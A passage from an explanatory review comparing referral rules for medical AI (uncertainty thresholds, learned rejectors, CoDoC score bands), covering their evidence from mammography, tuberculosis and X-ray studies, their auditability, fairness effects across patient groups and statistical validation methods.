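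The study is limited as evidence about referral for two reasons. On reviewed cases, the system combined the radiologist's answer with the AI's probability, whereas in referral the radiologist decides. The AI was also weak, since review could add 33 points only if the AI alone was wrong on at least a third of the X-rays. With a better AI, any rule would have less room to improve the results.

In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) trained rejectors on a frozen model. They used 324 chest X-rays that up to ten radiologists had read with and without AI assistance, and pooled the radiologists' answers because no single radiologist had read enough of the images. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time and the pooled radiologists 91.9%. A rejector choosing between them was also right 92.0% of the time, so learning when to defer did not improve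 accuracy over the AI alone.

Accuracy rose to 97.5% when the researchers added a third option, a radiologist who could see the AI's suggestions, with 38% of decisions going to radiologists. The two-way rejector did help on two larger sets of X-rays. It raised accuracy from 91.0% for the AI to 95.0% on one set, and from 94.0% for the radiologists to 95.3% on the other. Both sets used real radiologists' answers but simulated AI answers. The researchers did not test an uncertainty threshold.

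Zhan (2026), in *MPD²-Router*, reports a much larger gain for a rule that decides both whether to refer a retina photograph and which expert should get it. On the one collection with recorded glaucoma decisions by ophthalmologists, referring 49% of cases raised accuracy from 73.2% to 95.8%. This gain came from far fewer false alarms. Sensitivity fell from 92.2% to 84.3%, so the combined system missed more glaucoma than the AI alone. Zhan did not compare the rule with a plain threshold either, and because the AI alone was so inaccurate, a threshold might also have raised accuracy a lot.

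### The reply to the charge of opacity

Critics object that nobody can interpret a learned rejector, unlike a threshold, which anyone can understand. Defenders of learned rejectors reply that a threshold also relies on assumptions about the person who reviews the referred cases, but these are unstated.

Madras and colleagues compare the two costs and show that if the reader's loss is the same on every case, it acts as a fixed penalty, and deferral becomes rejection. A learned rule therefore reduces to one that ignores the reader when all cases are equally hard for the reader. For the 1,000 cases above, the reader's average error rate is 17.5%, which is wrong for every case because the true rate is either 5% or 30%.

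On this view, the threshold is easy to understand partly because it leaves unstated its least plausible assumption, that the human reader is likely to do better than the AI on the referred cases. A log of scores can show that the system followed its rule, but not that this assumption holds.

The reply somewhat overstates what a threshold assumes. Under Jitkrittum and colleagues' result, readers' error rates may vary as long as the cases the AI is least sure of are also the ones where referral helps most. A hospital can check this without a learned rejector by keeping its threshold and tabulating its readers' errors by type of case. It would need reader data to do so, and if it found error rates of 5% for one type and 30% for another, ignoring the difference would be hard to justify.

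A rule can also take account of the reader without being opaque. Dvijotham and colleagues' method, for instance, fits only a few numbers to reader data. Sun and colleagues reached their 97.5% with a neural network whose only input was which of 14 findings the system was looking for. Such a network always makes the same choice for the same finding, so a hospital could replace it with a printed table of 14 rows.

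## A middle course with few fitted parameters

Plain thresholds and learned rejectors differ mainly in how much fitting goes into the score. Rejectors like those of Soen and colleagues also end by applying a single cut-off. Some researchers therefore take a middle course, using reader data to decide which AI scores to refer but keeping the rule simple enough to draw on one line from 0 to 1.

The smallest step beyond a plain threshold is to keep the single number and use reader data only to choose it. Konuk, Welch and colleagues (2024) did this in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*. Using ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients, with about 14 doctors' assessments of each exam, they plotted the system's error at every referral rate. As the referral rate increases, the error first falls, because doctors do better than the AI on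 the exams it is least certain about, then rises once the system starts referring exams that the AI handles better. On a measure that combines missed cancers and false alarms, the best referral rate was about 5% with one way of estimating uncertainty and 40% with another. At its best setting, every system they tested outperformed both the doctors alone and the AI alone. However, they chose those settings using the test cases themselves, so the results overstate the systems' performance.

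### How CoDoC places the band

Dvijotham and colleagues, most of them at Google and DeepMind, developed CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), a score-band rule that works with a diagnostic model the hospital cannot alter.

The hospital starts with a tuning set of reader data, which doesn't have to include the images. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) write in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* that this set typically needs a few hundred cases.

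CoDoC then divides the cases into four groups, according to whether the patient had the disease and whether the reader flagged or cleared the case. For each group it estimates how common each AI score is. Raw counts would be jagged, so it uses kernel density estimation, which places a small hump at each case's score and adds the humps together. The estimate at 0.35 therefore also draws on cases that scored 0.33 or 0.38. CoDoC uses separate validation cases to set the width of the humps.

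These four curves give the advantage function, A(z), which measures how much the system gains by referring cases with AI score z. The gain is a weighted sum of sensitivity and specificity, with weight λ on sensitivity and 1 − λ on specificity. Below the AI's cut-off for calling disease, the AI answers "healthy", so referral changes the result only when the reader flags the case:

A(z) = λ · p(z, flagged | diseased) − (1 − λ) · p(z, flagged | healthy)

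Here p(z, flagged | diseased) is the share of all diseased cases that have score z and that the reader flags. Above the cut-off the AI answers "diseased", and referral matters only when the reader clears the case:

A(z) = (1 − λ) · p(z, cleared | healthy) − λ · p(z, cleared | diseased)

CoDoC refers a case when A(z) is positive, so the edges of the band lie where the function crosses zero.

Suppose a tuning set contains 100 cancers and 10,000 healthy exams, and the AI calls cancer at scores of 0.5 or more. Among exams scored between 0.3 and 0.4, the reader flags six cancers that the AI would have missed, but also 60 healthy women. Referring these exams raises sensitivity by 6 percentage points and lowers specificity by 0.6 points. The table shows this score range and three others, with λ at 0.5.

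| AI score | AI's answer | Change in sensitivity | Change in specificity | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.1 | Healthy | +1.0 | −4.0 | −1.5 |
| 0.3–0.4 | Healthy | +6.0 | −0.6 | +2.7 |
| 0.5–0.6 | Cancer | −1.0 | +1.6 | +0.3 |
| 0.9–1.0 | Cancer | −5.0 | +0.2 | −2.4 |

The rule refers the two middle ranges and leaves the extremes to the AI. If the hospital cares more about missed cancers and sets λ to 0.9, the referred band moves down the scale. The advantage for the lowest scores becomes +0.5, so those exams now go to the reader. The advantage between 0.5 and 0.6 falls to −0.7, so the AI keeps those exams. The hospital can make this change with the same tuning set.

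CoDoC compares the AI with the reader only on average, over all cases that share a score. It cannot learn that a reader struggles with blurred images unless those images also get distinctive scores.

### Why few cancers make a direct search unreliable

A simpler method is to try many pairs of cut-offs and keep the pair that does best on the tuning set. Dvijotham and colleagues call this threshold search and attribute it to the German mammography study. They object that many pairs often do equally well, so the data don't determine which one to choose.

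Suppose the AI missed only two cancers that the reader caught, with scores of 0.22 and 0.41, and that the AI and the reader agreed on every case between 0.10 and 0.22. The lower edge of the band could then lie anywhere between 0.10 and 0.22 without changing the results on the tuning set. A new exam with a score of 0.15 would go to a reader under some of these choices but not others. The search is limited by the small number of cancers. In a set with 26, each cancer changes the measured sensitivity by almost 4 points, however many thousands of healthy exams the set contains.

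Smoothing breaks the tie by assuming that cases with similar scores behave similarly. Dvijotham and colleagues compared the two methods in 2022 and found that this assumption made almost no difference on large tuning sets. The two methods gave nearly identical results on the British mammography set, which had 243 cancers for fitting the rule, and on the tuberculosis data described below.

Smoothing did better on new exams from NYU Langone Health in New York, where only 26 cancers were available for tuning. The test half contained only about 30 cancers. The preprint is also inconsistent about the data set's size, giving 7,074 tuning exams in one place and fewer than 1,000 samples in another. The result fits the theory, but it comes from a single data set and is weak evidence that smoothing is generally worthwhile.

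### What CoDoC achieved on past cases

The British test set covered 25,856 women, of whom 414 had biopsy-confirmed breast cancer within 39 months of the mammogram. In double reading, two readers interpret each exam and a third opinion may settle the result.

| British mammograms | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
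| CoDoC with one reader, set for specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

The result in the last row is the most convincing, because CoDoC did slightly better than double reading on both measures while cutting the number of reads per exam from 2.1 to 0.7. The other comparisons with double reading involve a trade-off. Dvijotham and colleagues counted a result as no worse if it fell short by less than 5 percentage points. That margin is generous for screening, where losing one point of specificity means about ten more false alarms per 1,000 women. They also describe CoDoC with one reader as more accurate than double reading, although its sensitivity was 3.2 points lower.

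The *Nature Medicine* version, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2023), reports 25% fewer false positives than double reading and 66% less work for clinicians. The preprint gives the same workload figure, but its specificities, shown in the table, imply about a fifth fewer false positives.

The preprint also reports results for readers whose decisions were not used to fit the rule. CoDoC improved sensitivity, specificity or both for each of them, with average gains of 5.4 points in sensitivity and 0.9 points in specificity. These readers worked in the same national screening programme as the others, so the result is limited evidence of how the rule would perform for readers with different training.

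In a harder test, the researchers applied the British system to exams from a US community screening centre, where the AI did worse than it had in Britain. They left the AI unchanged and refitted the band on 8,783 local exams, 139 of them with cancer. On new exams from the centre, one version of the rule reached a sensitivity of 56.9%, compared with 50.0% for the centre's readers and 48.3% for the AI. The confidence interval for the gain over the readers was wide, from 0.4 to 13.2 percentage points. Another version matched the readers' sensitivity and raised specificity from 88.0% to 91.2%, while the readers had to read fewer than half of the exams. Dvijotham and colleagues add that 40 local cases were enough to improve on both the AI and the readers, but the figures above come from fitting the band on all 8,783 exams.

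At NYU, with another developer's AI, CoDoC matched the readers' sensitivity of 96.7% and raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9%.

CoDoC also referred British women over 70 more often than others, although age was not one of its inputs. The AI gave these women more false alarms than the readers did. CoDoC recovered much of the difference from the AI's scores alone, but it did not outperform the readers in this group.

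All of these results come from replaying old records. Google funded the work, which Dvijotham and Cemgil call "purely theoretical". The simulation assumes that a reader would judge a referred exam the same way they judged it in ordinary work. A reader who knows that the AI has already removed the easy exams might be more careful, or might suspect cancer too often, and only a prospective trial can measure this effect.

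### When no band can help

In the tuberculosis test, five commercial AI products scored chest X-rays from 23,954 people at three screening centres in Dhaka. The scores were used to decide who should have an Xpert test, a genetic test for tuberculosis in sputum, and the Xpert result was the reference standard. The radiologists alone had a sensitivity of 89.4% and a specificity of 62.4%.

| Product | AI alone: sensitivity / specificity | CoDoC: sensitivity / specificity |
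|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9% / 65.6% | 90.5% / 68.3% |
| 2 | 89.5% / 62.5% | 89.3% / 64.2% |
| 3 | 89.7% / 62.7% | 89.2% / 67.7% |
| 4 | 91.9% / 67.9% | 90.6% / 70.8% |
| 5 | 92.8% / 69.1% | 91.8% / 71.7% |

For the first three products, CoDoC raised specificity with little loss of sensitivity, but it required one radiologist's reading for every three or four patients. Products 4 and 5 also seem to have gained specificity, but they lost a point or more of sensitivity, and Dvijotham and colleagues do not count these results as improvements.

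To test whether a better rule could have done more, the researchers fitted up to ten separate referral bands, instead of one, directly to the test cases. Because this rule had so much freedom and was fitted to the answers, its performance is an upper bound for any rule based only on the AI's score. For products 4 and 5, the bound was very close to what the AI achieved alone, so more tuning data or better cut-offs would have made little difference.

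A hospital with reader data can run this test before it builds anything. A bound close to the AI's own performance is a good reason to stop. A bound well above it shows only that a score-based rule might improve on the AI, because much of the apparent gain may come from fitting chance patterns in the test cases. The bound does not apply to rules that use more than the score, such as one that could recognise the type A cases in the earlier example.

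Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) applied similar reasoning to single thresholds in *Answer or Defer?* They asked eight vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, whether slices of brain scans showed a tumour or other gross abnormality, and how confident they were. They then used the true answers to test every possible threshold on the stated confidence. On 1,206 slices from patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, no threshold kept any model's error rate to 5% or less on the cases it retained. With a 10% limit, one model could keep 24.4% of the slices and the others at most 2.5%. This test leaves out the human reader, so it shows that the AI can safely decide almost no cases alone, while Dvijotham and colleagues' test shows whether the reader has anything to add.

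The brain scans also illustrate why two edges can be better than one threshold. The models' "tumour" answers were right much more often than their "no tumour" answers, and a band whose edges move independently can use that difference. With a permitted error rate of 20%, accepting every "tumour" answer let two of the models keep more slices than any confidence threshold did. But the test has to use the right patients. On scans of healthy volunteers, two models met the 20% limit without referring anything, and both were among the worst at finding abnormalities in the glioma patients.

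### Adding a few facts about the patient

Another small extension leaves readers out and adds information about the patient. Geric, Tavaziva and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the threshold*, pooled four studies of people who might have tuberculosis. For each of two commercial AI products, they fitted a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability:

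log-odds of tuberculosis = b₀ + b₁ · AI score + b₂ · age + b₃ · sex + b₄ · HIV status + b₅ · previous tuberculosis + a term for the study site

A threshold on this probability replaces the threshold on the AI score. Among 4,733 people, 805 of whom had tuberculosis, this change raised specificity at 90% sensitivity from 71% to 75% for one product and from 69% to 75% for the other. People above the threshold go on to a laboratory test rather than a reader, so the study shows how much a few patient variables can improve a threshold, but not how well they would predict a reader's errors.

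A single threshold on the combined probability amounts to a different threshold on the AI score for each kind of patient. Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025) set such thresholds directly in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, using data from 52,835 people screened in Uganda. They looked for the score at which about 2% of each group would test positive. That score was 0.47 for men under 40, 0.53 for older men, 0.52 for women under 40 and 0.89 for older women, whose X-rays often look abnormal for other reasons.

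At a specificity of 96.1%, these four thresholds found 76.9% of tuberculosis cases, compared with 75.0% for a single threshold of 0.65. Sung and colleagues call the gain modest. It was barely statistically significant, was not significant in several of their alternative analyses, and was measured on the same people they had used to set the thresholds. But a health worker could apply the rule from a card with four numbers on it.

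### Which of the threshold's advantages remain

Of the four advantages claimed for a single threshold, rules with a few fitted parameters best preserve the ability to state the rule and apply it again to a past case. An investigator can check a CoDoC decision by comparing the logged score with two cutoffs, and a decision under the Ugandan rule by looking up one of four numbers. Checking a decision from Geric and colleagues' model takes a short calculation, and the log must also contain the patient's age, HIV status and other inputs as they were on the day of the decision.

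Validation becomes harder because a hospital has to test the band's two edges together with the AI's cut-off for calling disease, which CoDoC also depends on. The hospital also needs data on how readers did on the same cases, because the position of the edges depends on their performance.

Resetting the rule still doesn't require retraining the AI. An operator can move the edges of a band by hand as easily as a threshold, and refitting them is a short calculation on an ordinary computer. But moving them by hand loses the benefit of fitting them, and refitting requires local reader data, as at the US screening centre. Geric and colleagues' model also includes a term for each of the four study sites, so a fifth site would need its own term estimated.

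CoDoC, unlike the patient-variable models, is fitted to readers' decisions, but it can learn so little from them that the damage is limited. It records only how well the readers do on average at each AI score, so one reader's blind spot matters only if it shifts that average at some score. A change in the readers' general standard shifts the average at every score and leaves the old thresholds in the wrong place.

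## What an auditor can see and a reader can predict

Calling a referral rule transparent can mean several things. Someone who audits the rule might ask:

1. Can the hospital state the rule in full?
2. Can anyone replay a past referral decision and get the same result?
3. Before the hospital changes a setting, can it list the cases that the change would affect?
4. Can anyone explain why a case received its score?

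A hospital that uses a threshold rule can easily state the rule, replay a decision and list the effects of a change. The rule doesn't make the score any easier to explain, because the score still comes from a neural network. A learned rejector is harder to state, since a full statement would include every fitted weight, but replaying its decisions and listing the effects of a change are easier than its critics tend to assume.

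### One disputed case under three rules

Suppose an AI system clears a woman's mammogram, no radiologist looks at it, and a year later her doctors find a cancer. She asks why nobody checked the exam. The AI had given it a disease score of 0.15, which the softmax formula turns into an uncertainty of 0.30.

| | Threshold rule | Score-band rule | Learned rejector |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the hospital logs | Score 0.15, uncertainty 0.30, threshold 0.40 | Score 0.15, band from 0.20 to 0.70 | Reader's estimated advantage −0.03, cut-off 0 |
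| What the auditor recomputes | The uncertainty and the comparison | The comparison, and the band's edges from the tuning set | The comparison, and the estimate by rerunning the rejector on the stored image |
| What the patient learns | The AI was not uncertain enough to involve a radiologist | On past exams with similar scores, referral caused too many false alarms for the cancers it caught | The system estimated that a radiologist was slightly less likely than the AI to be right |

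An auditor can replay all three decisions if the hospital kept the right records. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* proposes logging each case's identifier, the model version, the output probabilities, the threshold in force and the final decision. That paper's model learned from examples when to refer, yet an auditor could reconstruct its decisions from such a log. Replay therefore depends more on the records than on how simple the rule is, although a hospital with a learned rejector has to preserve two models instead of one.

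The explanations differ more. Under the threshold rule, the patient learns how unsure the AI was, but not whether a radiologist would have done better. The learned rejector estimates this, but she can't check the estimate. An auditor with reader data can check such estimates by taking past cases with outputs near −0.03 and counting how often the AI and the readers were right. The score-band explanation is already based on such counts.

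None of the three explains the 0.15, which is what matters most if the cancer was visible on the image.

### Listing the effects of a change

Raising a threshold can only remove referrals. If a hospital raises it from t to t′, the cases that change hands are exactly those with

t < u(x) ≤ t′

and every one of them moves from the reader to the AI. In the earlier example with 1,000 cases, raising the threshold so that the system refers 200 cases instead of 300 moves 100 cases. An auditor can pull those 100 from the log and examine them before the change takes effect. They contain 12 AI errors, which will now stand, and 10 reader errors, which will disappear. Even without knowing the true answers, the auditor knows that the change can add at most 100 errors.

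Replacing one trained rejector with another gives no such assurance. Each might refer 200 of the 1,000 cases with no overlap, so 400 cases would switch between the model and a human even though the referral rate stayed the same.

But this ordering comes from having a single frozen score, however it was produced. A frozen rejector also gives each case one number, so raising the cut-off can only remove referrals. The learned rules that Wundram and Baumgartner tested lack this ordering because each referral rate needed a newly trained model. CoDoC has it when an operator moves one edge of the band by hand, but not always when the operator changes the weight on missed cancers, which can move some exams into referral and others out of it.

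### Does a simple rule excuse an opaque score?

Computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is the best-known advocate of simple models for serious decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that people should use models they can understand from the start, instead of building opaque ones and explaining them afterwards. In *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), she and David Carlson define a black box as a model that is proprietary or whose calculations are too complicated for a human to understand. An interpretable model, by contrast, provides the reasoning behind each prediction.

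By this definition, a threshold on a deep network's score is still a black box. An auditor can follow the final comparison but not how the network calculated the score. A heat map of the pixels that most influenced the score would not satisfy Rudin either, because she objects to such after-the-fact explanations. Her argument applies to the diagnostic network itself. Whether an interpretable model could read mammograms as well is an empirical question, and a hospital that has bought a finished product can't act on the answer.

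Her argument does bear on the choice of rejector. It favours a learned rule with a few meaningful inputs over one that takes in the whole image, and such rules can give exact reasons. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) finds the smallest set of facts about a case that guarantees its referral, whatever the other facts are. The method works for linear models with two cut-offs. Suppose a hospital computes

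score = 4 × AI score + 0.5 if the patient is over 70 + 0.5 if she has had cancer before

and refers cases between 1.5 and 3.5. A woman over 70 with an AI score of 0.5 and no earlier cancer gets 2.5, so the system refers her. With an AI score of 0.5, the total would lie between 2 and 3 for any age and history, which means that the AI score alone explains the referral. The hospital can tell her truthfully that her age made no difference. However, the explanation again ends at the AI score.

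*Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) applies learned referral to models that first predict named features, such as whether an X-ray shows a nodule, and then base their diagnosis on them. The system learns when to refer from the same features, so its developers can trace a referral back to them. A learned rule can therefore be easier to explain than a plain threshold if its inputs are ones that people understand.

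### What readers learn to expect

Transparency also matters to the reader, who sees a stream of cases but not how the rule applies to the AI's scores. The classic evidence that people work better with a predictable AI comes from *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019). For each version of a game, the researchers hired 25 online workers to work with an AI called Marvin, which judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. Workers could accept Marvin's answer, which earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, or decline it and neither gain nor lose money. Accepting therefore made money on average only when Marvin had more than an 80% chance of being right. The workers could not judge the objects themselves, so they had to learn when Marvin made mistakes.

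Workers scored higher when one combination of features, such as red and square, described all of Marvin's errors than when describing them took two. They generally scored lower when the objects had more visible features. When Marvin erred only on objects that fitted the error pattern, the share of workers choosing correctly rose towards 100% over time, even if Marvin got some of those objects right. When Marvin erred on 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and 15% of the rest, the share stayed close to 50%.

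The contrast may overstate how badly scattered errors confuse people. When Marvin was wrong 15% of the time outside the pattern, accepting its answer in those cases earned an average of 1 cent, compared with 4 cents when it was always right, so workers had less to gain from learning the pattern. Bansal and colleagues also dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to exclude people who weren't trying.

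These results support a threshold less than they might seem to, because Marvin's errors followed a simple pattern in features the workers could see. A threshold applies to a network's score, and the images above it may have nothing obvious in common. A radiologist would find it easier to learn a table of findings, like the 14-row one that could replace Sun and colleagues' rejector.

More recent experiments suggest that readers can misunderstand even a plainly announced referral. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 US clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they decided whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung disease. They handled three cases without AI, then six with it. One group saw all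 the AI's predictions. For the other, the researchers used the known diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction and a few correct ones, and showed the message "the model defers to you" instead. The table covers the predictions chosen for withholding.

| | No AI | All predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
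| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatment back to its usual level, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI. They may have taken a missing prediction to mean that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had all confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. The rate of missed treatments was 13 percentage points above the level without AI among clinicians who had never used such a tool and 2 points above it among those who had, although the two groups also differed in age and training. The clinicians could still see the AI's other predictions for the same patient, so the effect may be smaller when a system refers the whole case.

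The mix of referred cases can also change how readers perform. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, asked 226 people to sort 150 galaxy images into smooth and non-smooth. The images came from a pool that a learned rule had referred. Participants classified 72% of the smooth images correctly when half of the images were smooth, but 62% when 90% were smooth. Accuracy on non-smooth images was also lower when they were in the majority. Participants may have expected a more even mix and started to doubt correct answers after a long run of the same one, but the evidence for this explanation is exploratory. The participants were not experts, and nobody told them whether their answers were right.

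Thresholds and learned rules both refer an uneven mix of cases. On chest X-rays where the rarer class made up 3.2% of the training images, an uncertainty threshold set to refer 10% of cases referred 48% of that class, and two learned rules referred 38% and 46%. A hospital may want to send more of the rare disease to radiologists, but the uneven mix means that moving a threshold can change the reader's error rate even on cases that were already going to the reader. An auditor can therefore list every case that the move reassigns and still misjudge its effect on patients. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling readers that the mix may be uneven, which a hospital could do under any rule whose referrals it monitors.

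Neither of these recent experiments tested whether readers can predict a threshold's referrals better than a learned rejector's. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared different patterns of AI error.

### Effects that a simple rule can hide

A rule that everyone can read may still treat groups of people very differently. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested confidence thresholds on five datasets of photos, text or chest X-rays. In each, the model had learned a misleading association. The X-ray model had to detect fluid around the lung, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. It learned to rely on tubes and other devices, so it did badly on patients who had the fluid but no device, and who may not have been diagnosed yet.

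On all five datasets, referring more cases raised average accuracy on the retained ones. Accuracy for the worst group rose much less, and sometimes fell. On a language task, keeping only the most confident half of the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. When the task was to identify hair colour in photos of celebrities, the worst group's accuracy fell as the threshold became stricter. Uncertainty scores from Monte Carlo dropout gave similar results.

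A stricter threshold removes the model's least confident answers, which helps a group only if the model's more confident answers for that group are right more often. Jones and colleagues give each case a margin, which is the model's confidence, with a minus sign if its answer is wrong. The threshold therefore removes the cases with margins closest to zero. Suppose the margins in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. In a group with an average margin of 1, the model is right 84% of the time, and referring every case with confidence below 1 raises its accuracy on the remaining cases to 96%. In a group with an average margin of −0.5, the model is right 31% of the time, and the same threshold lowers its accuracy on the remaining cases to 18%, because most of its confident answers are wrong. Jones and colleagues prove that for a broad class of symmetric curves, a stricter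 threshold always helps a group that starts above 50% accuracy and always hurts one that starts below. If the curve is lopsided, a stricter threshold can reduce accuracy even for a group that starts above 50%.

An auditor could easily miss this. In the earlier example, a threshold refers 200 of 1,000 cases, which lowers the AI's error rate from 8% on all cases to 3.75% on the remaining 800. Suppose the cases come from two groups, and the reader errs on 10% of referred cases in each.

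| | Group A (900 cases) | Group B (100 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors without referral | 45 (5.0%) | 35 (35.0%) |
| Cases referred | 170 | 30 |
| AI errors among them | 42 | 8 |
| Retained error | 0.4% | 38.6% |
| System error | 2.2% | 30.0% |

The retained error for group B rises even though the system refers a larger share of its cases. If we also count the reader's decisions, both groups end up with fewer errors than before, but group B gains far less. Its patients were 7 times as likely as group A's to get a wrong answer before referral, and are 13.5 times as likely with it. Jones and colleagues measured only the retained cases, so their results do not show whether referral would leave the worst group better or worse off overall.

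Moving the threshold does not fix the problem. Jones and colleagues had more success retraining the model to minimise its error on the group where it performed worst. With that model, stricter thresholds improved accuracy for every group, but the training needed a group label for each case.

The choice of score matters too. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) compared two scores from the same frozen models on photographs of birds, the margin between the two highest outputs and the highest output alone. With thresholds set to retain about 80% of images, the margin score left the least-retained group 13 to 22 percentage points below the overall retention rate, depending on the model. The highest-output score left it only 4 to 6 points below, but increased errors on retained images by about 2 points. On a second set of photographs, the highest-output score raised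 the error rate in the worst group by 5 to 7 points, and for one model it did not narrow the gap in retention. Both rules fit on one line, but a reader could not predict these differences from the rules alone. The groups were defined by photographic background, so the results are weak evidence of how large such gaps would be between groups of patients.

Sahoo and colleagues also prove that groups have equal referral rates at every threshold only if the score is statistically independent of group membership. That is unlikely when a model was trained on less data from some groups than from others. According to *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026), a confidence threshold refers cases from the smallest subgroups most often. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) describe how loan applicants from groups with thin credit records could more often have to wait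 for a loan officer to decide without the AI's prediction, while others get a quicker decision. This difference may raise questions under UK equality law. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) raises the possibility of an institution deliberately referring people it would rather not serve, with uncertainty as the excuse.

A rule can account for such effects, but this makes it somewhat less simple. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) tested such a rule on income predictions. When the system declined to answer based on uncertainty alone, false negative rates differed by up to 40 percentage points, with the widest gap between white men and Black women. A rule that also rejected predictions at high risk of being unfair reduced the largest gap to 20 points.

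Learned rejectors can also have hidden effects, for example when they pick up a shortcut in their training data. Under either type of rule, an auditor has to tabulate referrals and errors by group at every setting the hospital might use. This requires group labels and true diagnoses, including for the retained cases that no reader saw. Small groups may have too few cases for reliable estimates. Sahoo and colleagues do not report a group's error rate if the model retained fewer than 25 of its cases.

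## How much evidence each rule needs before approval

Checks like these need cases with known answers, which take time and money to collect. Supporters of a single threshold argue that it needs fewer of these cases than a learned rejector does, because it has only one quantity to validate.

### Error-free cases and lucky thresholds

Suppose a hospital wants to be 95% confident that the AI errs on fewer than 1% of the cases it retains. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in n retained cases would be 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. So 299 retained cases without an error are enough. A test that allows one error needs 473 cases, and one that allows three needs 773. The hospital has to choose its test in advance, because extending it after each error would give a bad system extra chances to pass.

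An AI that errs on 0.5% of cases, half the limit, still has a 78% chance of failing the smallest test by making at least one error in 299 cases. Those 299 include only cases the AI decides itself rather than refers to a human. The Utrecht system kept 38% of exams, so a similar system would need about 790 exams to yield 299.

These numbers apply to one threshold that the hospital chose before the test. If it tries 100 thresholds and keeps the best, each one is another chance to pass by luck. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives a formula by which 100 independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false pass more than 99% of the time. Thresholds tested on the same cases are far from independent, so the real risk is lower, but the hospital doesn't know by how much.

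The usual precaution is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% among the thresholds as before. Each of the 100 thresholds then has to pass at the 0.05% level, which raises the number of error-free cases needed from 299 to 757.

### Testing thresholds in order

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, describe a way to avoid this correction, called fixed-sequence testing. For a referral threshold it works as follows:

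1. Before looking at the AI's errors, the hospital lists its thresholds in order, starting with the strictest, which refers the most cases.
2. It tests the first threshold at the full 5% level.
3. If that threshold passes, the hospital tests the next one, again at 5%.
4. It stops at the first failure and may use any threshold that passed.

The hospital needs no correction because it can approve a threshold whose true error rate is above the limit only if it approves the first such threshold in the list. The chance of that is at most 5%. With a limit of 1%, 299 error-free retained cases are therefore enough again, even if the list contains 100 thresholds.

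The guarantee holds for any order fixed in advance. Starting with the strictest threshold is more productive because the thresholds most likely to pass come first.

The earlier example with 1,000 cases shows what the method can save. Suppose the hospital wants a retained error of at most 4% and considers 50 thresholds, including the four below. The bounds are again Clopper-Pearson.

| Cases referred | AI errors on retained cases | Bound when tested in order | Bound with Bonferroni correction |
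|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6 in 500 | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| 400 | 11 in 600 | 3.0% | 4.2% |
| 300 | 18 in 700 | 3.8% | 5.0% |
| 200 | 30 in 800 | 5.1% | 6.3% |

If the thresholds in between follow the same trend, the hospital can get down to 300 referrals or slightly fewer by testing in order. With the correction, it would have to stop between 400 and 500. The AI and its errors are the same in both cases, but with the less efficient test the readers would have to review at least 100 extra cases in every 1,000.

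A weakness of fixed-sequence testing is that one early failure ends it. This can happen if the AI makes many errors among its most confident answers, as in Doku's inversion zones, or if the first threshold retains too few cases. With a 4% limit, a threshold must retain at least 74 cases to pass even if the AI gets all of them right, so one that retains only 50 cannot pass. The hospital can avoid this by using the scores of earlier cases to choose a sensible starting threshold.

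Angelopoulos and colleagues also allow several starting points, but each then needs more evidence. With five, the 5% allowed chance of a wrong approval is split evenly, leaving 1% for each, and a 1% error limit requires 459 error-free cases instead of 299.

The guarantee holds simultaneously for all the thresholds that passed, so an operator can later move between them without another test, provided the incoming cases have not changed. This supports the claim that a threshold is easy to reset, but only within the range the hospital has already tested.

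### A learned rejector can pass the same test

This argument holds regardless of where the score came from. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove their result for any frozen model, however complex, as long as the test cases are drawn independently from the population the system will serve.

A hospital can therefore replace the uncertainty score with a learned rejector's estimate of the reader's advantage, g(x). It lists cut-offs on g(x) from the most referrals to the fewest and tests them in that order, counting the AI's errors on the retained cases as before. For a 1% limit it needs 299 error-free cases, whether the score comes from a simple formula or a large neural network. *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2022) applies the same method to recommendation lists, starting with short ones and lengthening them until the test fails.

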